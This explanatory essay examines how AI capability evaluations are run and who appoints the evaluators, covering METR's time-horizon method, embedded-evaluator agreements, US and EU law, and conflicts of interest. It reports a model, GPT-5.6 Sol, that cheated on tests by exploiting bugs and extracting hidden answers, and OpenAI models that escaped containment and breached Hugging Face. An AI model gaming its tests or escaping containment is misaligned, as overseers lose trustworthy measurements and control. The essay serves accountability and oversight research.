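# Who should choose the evaluators of AI capabilities, and when a specialist's reassessment should replace the first verdict

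## What a capability evaluation is and where judgement enters it

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, and includes the grading and interpretation of the results. The capability may be mathematical reasoning, programming, legal analysis or finding security holes in software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) distinguishes these tests from impact evaluations, which measure what happens once people use a system in the real world. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes other evaluations that look for bad behaviour, such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures.

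Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and firms that might adopt it use them to decide which tasks it could take over. Hardly any of them repeat the test. They rely on a verdict, such as "solved", "not solved" or "threshold reached", which depends on choices somebody made during the evaluation.

A capability evaluation can involve six roles. The developer is the company or team that built the system. The appointing party decides who tests it. The evaluator runs the test or interprets it. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, judges single outputs, and where graders disagree an adjudicator turns their assessments into one verdict. The user of the verdict may be an official, a customer or the developer's own management. One body can hold several of these roles, and a developer that tests its model with its own staff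 and then decides on the release holds all six. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, was in effect both appointing party and evaluator when it tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of its past evaluations as partnerships with developers, but those of DeepSeek and Qwen as done with "no company involvement".

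### From the choice of tasks to the published result

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work alone. On tasks they can complete, AI systems are usually several times faster than people. METR has described the measurement procedure step by step, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and elsewhere, so it is easy to find the points at which somebody has to make a choice.

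Somebody first has to choose the tasks. METR's come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Other tasks would give a different number. One of the measure's main authors reported in a 2026 METR piece on its limitations that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the system to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Tasks closer to a developer's daily work can also look harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's AI agents (models equipped with tools, which work through many steps) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model. These figures are not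 comparable with METR's, since OpenAI used its own tasks and its own estimates of their length, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would get a different idea of what the systems can do from one who saw only METR's.

Changing the tasks can change the result even when the evaluator stays the same. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimates for models it had already measured shifted, which METR attributed mainly to the changed tasks and random noise (METR, 2026).

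The time horizon also needs a human baseline. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Using the arithmetic mean instead would raise the average times by about 25%, according to METR's notes on limitations. Leaving out failed human attempts shortens the measured task lengths, and top engineers at AI companies would be faster than the people METR hired. These conventions are judgement calls rather than errors, and the author defends them on the grounds that METR applied them consistently.

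The next step is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to get the best performance from a system. METR tries a new model on a small trial set of tasks, picks the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and removes spurious failures. It then launches six independent runs on every task in the larger test set, about a thousand runs in all, and checks afterwards whether the model had a large enough text budget. The choice of tools and the size of the budget can both change the verdict, because a failed run looks the same whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of budget. Calendar time matters for the same reason. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and narrowed its assessment, although the voluntary standard on which it reported says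 that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

How much judgement grading takes depends on the task. Automatic checks can grade a computer program, in which case the judgement goes into writing the checks. Other outputs need a grader, and Carro and colleagues advise choosing one carefully. They say an AI grader should ideally not be the model under test or a related model, because models tend to rate their own outputs more highly. The grading method can matter as much as the choice of grader. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders score the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's next round of measurements, which included more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees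 considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. No automatic check could have produced that verdict, because it depends on what METR's staff regard as useful. They are well placed to know, but another group of specialists might judge the designs differently.

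Then somebody sets the pass mark. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With *t* for the time a human needs, it has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter. Whether 50% or 80% is the right mark depends on the use: METR's notes point out that some work is worth automating only above 98% reliability, which the present suite is far too small to measure. And since the whole curve has only two parameters, better results on very hard tasks can flatten it and so *lower* the 80% figure, an odd outcome that the author concedes. In tests for dangerous abilities the pass mark is usually a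 threshold in a policy document, often one that the developer wrote.

Turning the number into a claim about the model requires interpretation. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The notes' author reports having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Ranking two models by their central estimates alone probably means ranking them by noise. Generalising from the test suite to ordinary work requires an even larger inference, because the human professionals who attempted METR's tasks lacked the background knowledge that an employee has of a familiar project.

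Finally, somebody decides what to publish. METR says that it releases an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, and that its list should not be taken as a complete record of the most capable models. Other parties may also have a say. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own progress, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from the November 2026 report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material proprietary. Readers have METR's conclusion that development was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but most of them cannot redo the analysis behind it.

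### GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three results

A single choice in grading can matter more than everything else in an evaluation. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR began measuring the model's time horizon in the usual way and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

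METR worked out the horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates 270 hours into nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, and notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind the same company's Claude Mythos. The scoring rule therefore determines whether Sol is behind a competitor or far ahead of it. The upper end of the interval for the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data barely limit how high the estimate could be.

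There is a case for scoring a run that ends in an exploit as a failure, scoring it as a success, or discarding it. Failure is the natural mark because the model did not accomplish the task as METR set it, but this understates the model's ability if it could also have finished the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with hours of engineering that it skipped, though finding the exploit may have taken real skill of a different sort. Discarding such runs is less neutral than it sounds, because they are not a random sample, and doing so left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. All three rules also depend on METR catching the cheating. It flags suspicious runs with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then settle the scores. The evaluator may even be partly responsible for how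 much a model cheats, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect it.

METR drew the right conclusion from this spread: "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". Its suite is in any case unreliable above 16 hours. METR still judged in the post that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the developer's figures and past experience, and the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

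METR built the test suite, ran it, graded the runs and adjudicated the doubtful ones. OpenAI built the model, gave METR access to it, supplied the other scores and wrote the threshold. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that this review covered only confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

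### What a developer wants from a verdict

Developers often want a high score, but a low one is more convenient for them when the test measures a dangerous capability. A high score in programming or mathematics draws customers and supports the claim that a new model improves on the last one. If a model appears very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may have to restrict what the general public can do with it, as NPR explains, and a result above a danger threshold can delay a release.

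A developer's interests in advertising a model's skill and in ruling out danger can both bear on the same score. A horizon of 270 hours would have been a remarkable advertisement for Sol's programming ability, but it would also have made it much harder to say that the model fell short of the self-improvement threshold. An outsider therefore cannot correct for a developer's influence by marking every favourable score down a little, because the direction of the likely error depends on what the score is for. Outsiders should be suspicious of generous grading when the developer is advertising skill, and of weak elicitation when it is ruling out danger.

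### First verdicts, later verdicts and two separate questions

A first-pass evaluation is the earliest assessment of a claim that leads to a stated verdict. A reassessment is a later assessment of the same claim, whether by re-grading the outputs, re-running the test or checking the test itself. When METR's reviewers re-score a flagged run before publication, that is still part of the first pass. If another group obtained the Sol runs and scored them again, that would be a reassessment.

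Supersession means that a later verdict replaces the earlier one, rather than both being kept and weighed against each other. METR's tracker is a mild example. It labels the estimates from the enlarged suite "current" and keeps the older series beside them as the original computations. METR made both sets of estimates and used more tasks the second time, so few people would object. Supersession is much harder to justify when a different evaluator, with different knowledge and perhaps different loyalties, contradicts the first.

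Two questions need separate answers. The first is who should choose the evaluators, given that the developer has an interest in the outcome. This question concerns conflicts of interest, which are stakes in the verdict that could influence an evaluator's judgement, whether or not they do. The second is whether, and under what conditions, a reassessment by specialists in the subject should replace the first verdict. This question concerns domain match, the degree to which an evaluator's expertise covers the particular subject and task.

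In practice, expertise and independence conflict. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations assessing their own systems benefit from access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving than outsiders. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Even if a regulator, rather than OpenAI, had arranged METR's access to Sol, METR would still have had to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Excellent software engineers employed by OpenAI might decide that correctly and still give a sceptical outsider little reason to believe them.

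## Who chooses the evaluators of frontier AI today

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, usually chooses who evaluates it. Governments choose their own testers but mostly need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and researchers who work without permission can test only what the public can already use. Whoever pays for an evaluation, gives the evaluator access to the model or decides what is published can also influence it. A developer can give up one of these powers, such as choosing the evaluator, and keep the others.

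### Four arrangements in use

Developers' own staff do the core testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process. An internal team first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the team tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company appoints and pays these testers, usually gives them better access than outsiders get, and chooses which results appear in the system card, the report that comes with a new model. System cards can give little detail about how the company reached its results, according to NPR.

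The developer also decides when outsiders come in and how deeply they look. Sometimes outsiders can practically do no more than check the company's own work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this review. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the assessors' comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. However, OpenAI chose the assessors and decided which of their recommendations to accept.

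More often the invited organisation runs its own tests. METR does this, as do Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave. OpenAI's 2025 post includes illustrative extracts from its contracts with such evaluators. An evaluator may use its findings for research, but it must submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The outputs of unreleased models are confidential. The terms of the agreement are too, so an evaluator that found them too restrictive could not simply have quoted them. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives the company more discretion than the confidentiality check, because the two sides may disagree about whether a finding is accurate.

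OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result, but some decline. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to models and free use of them. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, attributed the rush to the companies having "all the bargaining power". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, trace that power to developers' control of the data, logs and model access that evaluations need.

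Government institutes are the main alternative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies, so the state appoints and pays their staff. OpenAI names both among the organisations it works with. Developers still decide who gets access to their models and in what form (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026), so a government that picks its own testers has to negotiate access for them.

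An institute can also take part in a government evaluation but have very little control over it. Adan and colleagues examined the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes and recorded what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and the United Kingdom led, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. The paper separates authority over design (deciding what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access). Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, in which evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence.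 The sample is small and comes from public documents, but the finding is plausible because whoever controls the computers and the model access can stop the test.

Finally, researchers can appoint themselves and test a model without permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. They find their own funding and need nobody's approval to publish. But they can't examine a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. If the developer keeps the model's internal workings private, researchers can only send it questions and read the answers, which isn't enough for many rigorous audits. They may also lose their access or face legal threats, according to earlier research cited by Adan and colleagues.

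### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI chose the reviewers for METR's most prominent review of 2026, but METR took no payment for the work, as CNBC (2026) reported. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source developers. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a third researcher to reconstruct what had happened. CNBC describes the third person as a contractor, while Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the same person as a researcher from another nonprofit.

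METR could afford to refuse OpenAI's fee. On 14 August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for risk assessments, incident investigations and other projects. It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, though the figures aren't quite comparable because donors may fulfil their commitments over several years. METR is still a small organisation, with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

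The reviewers were short of time on site. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three reviewers, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Although none of this suggests that OpenAI dictated the findings, the company decided whom to invite and how long they could stay, and METR's finances had no bearing on either decision.

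### Two pledges, an accord and three dismissals

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices and use its equipment and some of its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September that included employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

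Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator within days. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly. According to CNBC, it justified the payment by saying the work was urgent, and acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. The two firms' press releases did not mention this as a possible conflict, according to NPR.

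On 29 September President Trump presented a one-page accord at the White House, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Among other things, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also has few rules for appointing auditors. Each company is to choose its own, and the signatories did not specify who would fund the auditors, what they would see or to whom they would report.

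In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees the week before. A spokesperson accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that fear of engaging with outsiders would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety in private. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

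The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee who tells an evaluator something that company policy restricts is both talking to an evaluator and, in the employer's eyes, mishandling information. The dispute is over whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or discouraging scrutiny, and the public statements don't settle it. Either way, staff who see colleagues lose their jobs in such circumstances have a reason to say less to the next evaluator, even one their employer invited.

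### The terms Anthropic offered

By mid-October the argument had moved from whether to admit evaluators to what they could publish. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

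On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but kept the right to demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

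METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after that review, so SecureBio's prospects of better access depend on the company whose work it is reviewing.

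In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also expects an evaluator to be expert in assessing frontier models and in the ways evaluations go wrong, to hold no equity in the developer, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the remaining conditions, which are sufficient access and the freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. The company compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' desk and computer but not their appointment, because a bank does not pick its examiners or list what they may not see.

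The right to publish has already made a difference. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also published a verdict less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the terms of the lowest tier, Anthropic could have refused permission to publish that finding.

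### The terms OpenAI offered

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The researchers had deep access to internal code and documentation, but worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

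The larger programme followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Most of their work goes beyond narrow capability evaluation to examine how models behave and whether safeguards hold. The terms differ considerably between organisations.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI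 refused.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes go first to OpenAI's executives and finally to the same committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but no body outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule a refusal.

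Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. *Mother Jones* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees the team may speak to.

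METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, both focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will have a role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, helping to debug models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

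NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. It quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that access to staff matters because they tell an evaluator what it is missing. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list.

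OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz approves of the four choices and welcomes the programme as voluntary, but concludes that it does not meet the September pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. His reading of the terms is hard to dispute, since Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is less clear that OpenAI acted voluntarily, because the announcement followed months of disclosures about its agents and, as ITPro notes, came amid political pressure.

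### What the law requires

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either to check compliance with the Act when the information it requested from the developer is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and the developer has no say in who they are. The Commission may also request access to the model, including its source code, and may fine a developer that refuses. But Article 92 is a power to investigate particular models, and most evaluations will take place without it.

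The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with routine testing. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Developers search for and appoint the evaluators themselves. These terms are consistent with NPR's summary that the EU recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

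American lawmakers have focused on who may call themselves an evaluator. Several measures create independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are expert bodies with a state licence or designation to check AI systems against set criteria. The table is based on the survey of US legislation by Kalkar and colleagues. Its last column shows what each measure implies for how evaluators are appointed.

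| Measure | Status | Main provision | Does the developer still pick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs; developers have no duty to use one | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit on catastrophic risk from 2028 | Apparently yes |
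| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | In a pilot, the state may select up to five IVOs to assess systems against its own risk standards | The state selects the IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months by a federally licensed IVO | Probably, from a licensed list |

California's SB 813 calls for would-be IVOs to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. That may keep out unqualified evaluators, but a developer can still hire a designated organisation, somebody else or nobody. Anthropic supported both Californian bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, CNBC reports. Neither law restricts either company's choices. At the federal level, however, OpenAI says it would prefer independent technical assessments to be compulsory.

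Illinois has gone further by requiring developers to be audited starting in 2028. Around the time of the accord, NPR reported that no laws mandated third-party evaluation. That was true of laws already in force, but Illinois had already enacted its requirement. Kalkar and colleagues describe the auditors as qualified professionals and do not mention the state assigning them, so developers will presumably hire their own.

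The FRONTIER bill would require developers to have their AI evaluated and would license the evaluators through the Department of Commerce. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the text, had earlier proposed a "marketplace" of independent verification organisations (IVOs), in which government authorises the organisations that may test AI companies. If the bill became law on that model, the department would decide which organisations were eligible, and developers would probably still choose among them.

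## Conflicts of interest and how they change verdicts

A conflict of interest is a stake in the verdict, so even an honest evaluator can have one. An engineer who would never change a score for money still has a conflict if she owns shares in the developer. Outsiders cannot see how she reached her judgement, but they can often find out what she owns and who paid her, so rules on conflicts cover stakes rather than motives.

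Money is the most familiar stake, but people who judge AI systems can have several others.

| Stake | How it could change a verdict | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The evaluator settles doubtful gradings, or words its conclusion, to suit the client | What the developer wants |
| Shares in the developer | The evaluator plays down or delays findings that would lower the company's value | What the developer wants |
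| Hope of repeat work | The evaluator avoids a reputation for being difficult, for instance by not pressing for harder tests | What the developer wants |
| Dependence on access | The evaluator accepts a narrow scope, or cuts to its report, so that the developer invites it back | What the developer wants |
| Future jobs | Individual staff soften their criticism of a company they would like to join | What the developer wants |
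| Authorship of the test | The author defends flawed tasks, or reads more into a score than the test supports | Towards trusting the test |
| Rivalry | A competitor puts little effort into elicitation or grades harshly | Against the developer |
| National interest | A government tester picks tasks on which foreign models do badly | Against foreign developers |
| Public commitment to a view of AI risk | The evaluator sets the pass mark, or interprets an unclear result, in line with what it has said before | Towards that view |

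An evaluator that refuses a fee, as METR does for its risk assessments, removes only one conflict of interest, because it still depends on developers for access.

The hope of repeat work may matter more than the fee itself. If the developer pays whatever the result, the evaluator's only reason to please it is the chance of another contract. Some evidence comes from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to judge how likely the bond is to default. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two relevant studies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance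 team judged packages of loans more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Both teams belonged to the same agency, so a general lack of expertise there would not explain the gap.

Rivalry, national interest and public commitments are easier to overlook because they can make an evaluator look independent. An organisation that has warned for years about dangerous AI would find it awkward to report that a powerful new model is harmless, and one that has mocked such warnings would find it awkward to report that the model is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit roles. Neither rule would reveal a commitment of this kind. Several of the paper's authors also have a stake in its proposal, because they work at METR,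 Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates for the audits it recommends. This matters less than it would for a capability verdict, because readers can check the proposal's arguments, whereas they usually can't repeat an evaluator's assessment of an unreleased model.

### Picking among honest evaluators

A developer can distort a published verdict without influencing any evaluator, simply by choosing which result to publish. Suppose that a model's true score on some test is 50. Three evaluators measure it honestly, and each makes an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each of them is right on average. The developer sees all three results and publishes only the highest. The expected value of the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution is 3/(2√π), or about 0.846, so the published score will on average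 be

50 + 10 × 3/(2√π) ≈ 58.5

A developer that publishes only the lowest result will report about 41.5 on average. The two figures differ by 17 points, even though the model is the same and both results are reported truthfully.

Being able to choose among three evaluators' verdicts can more than double the chance of getting a wrong one. If the mark for "solved" is 60, a single evaluator will wrongly pass this model about 16% of the time, but at least one of three will pass it about 40% of the time. The same applies to danger thresholds, where a developer wants a low score. If the threshold is 40, which the model really exceeds, one evaluator would wrongly clear it about 16% of the time, and a developer that could choose among three would have a clean verdict to publish about 40% of the time.

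The distortion grows with the number of evaluators. The best of two results averages 55.6, and the best of ten averages 65.4. The distortion also grows in proportion to the size of the errors, so developers have the most to gain from choosing the best result when measurement is poor. Shared errors reduce the distortion. If three evaluators use some of the same flawed tasks and their errors have a correlation of one half, the best of their three results averages about 56.

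The calculation assumes that the developer can see all the results before choosing which to publish, and that readers don't allow for this. A reader who knew that the developer had asked three evaluators and published the highest score could subtract 8.5 points. The corrected figure would still be less precise than the average of all three results, with a standard error of about 7.5 points compared with 5.8. But a reader who doesn't know whether the developer asked one evaluator or three can't tell whether to subtract anything. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) analyses this problem for credit ratings. In its model, uncertainty about undisclosed ratings can lead issuers to disclose selectively, which makes ratings less informative even though investors allow for the bias when they price the investment.

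Developers can seek a favorable verdict by choosing among benchmarks, settings of the same model, or reports that they have a contractual right to keep private. These choices are less conspicuous than commissioning three parallel evaluations and withholding two, which there is no public evidence that any frontier developer has done. A developer that knows evaluators' habits can also choose a favorable evaluator before the test. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, so a developer that knew each evaluator's scoring rule could have predicted much of the verdict before anyone ran the model.

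Economists call the equivalent practice in finance ratings shopping. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model it with an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, where only a bad investment can default. A rating agency quotes its fee, then receives a private signal about the investment's quality that is correct with probability between one half and one. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. The agency can inflate a rating to win the fee, but it loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults.

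Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of conditions, a market with two competing credit rating agencies is less efficient than one with a single agency. Two ratings could give investors more information, but they also give the issuer a second chance at a good rating, and the issuer can take advantage of trusting investors by buying only the best one. Agencies also inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them more business, and during booms, when more investors are trusting and the risk of being caught is lower. If issuers paid upfront, agencies would lose the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers could still shop for favorable ratings.

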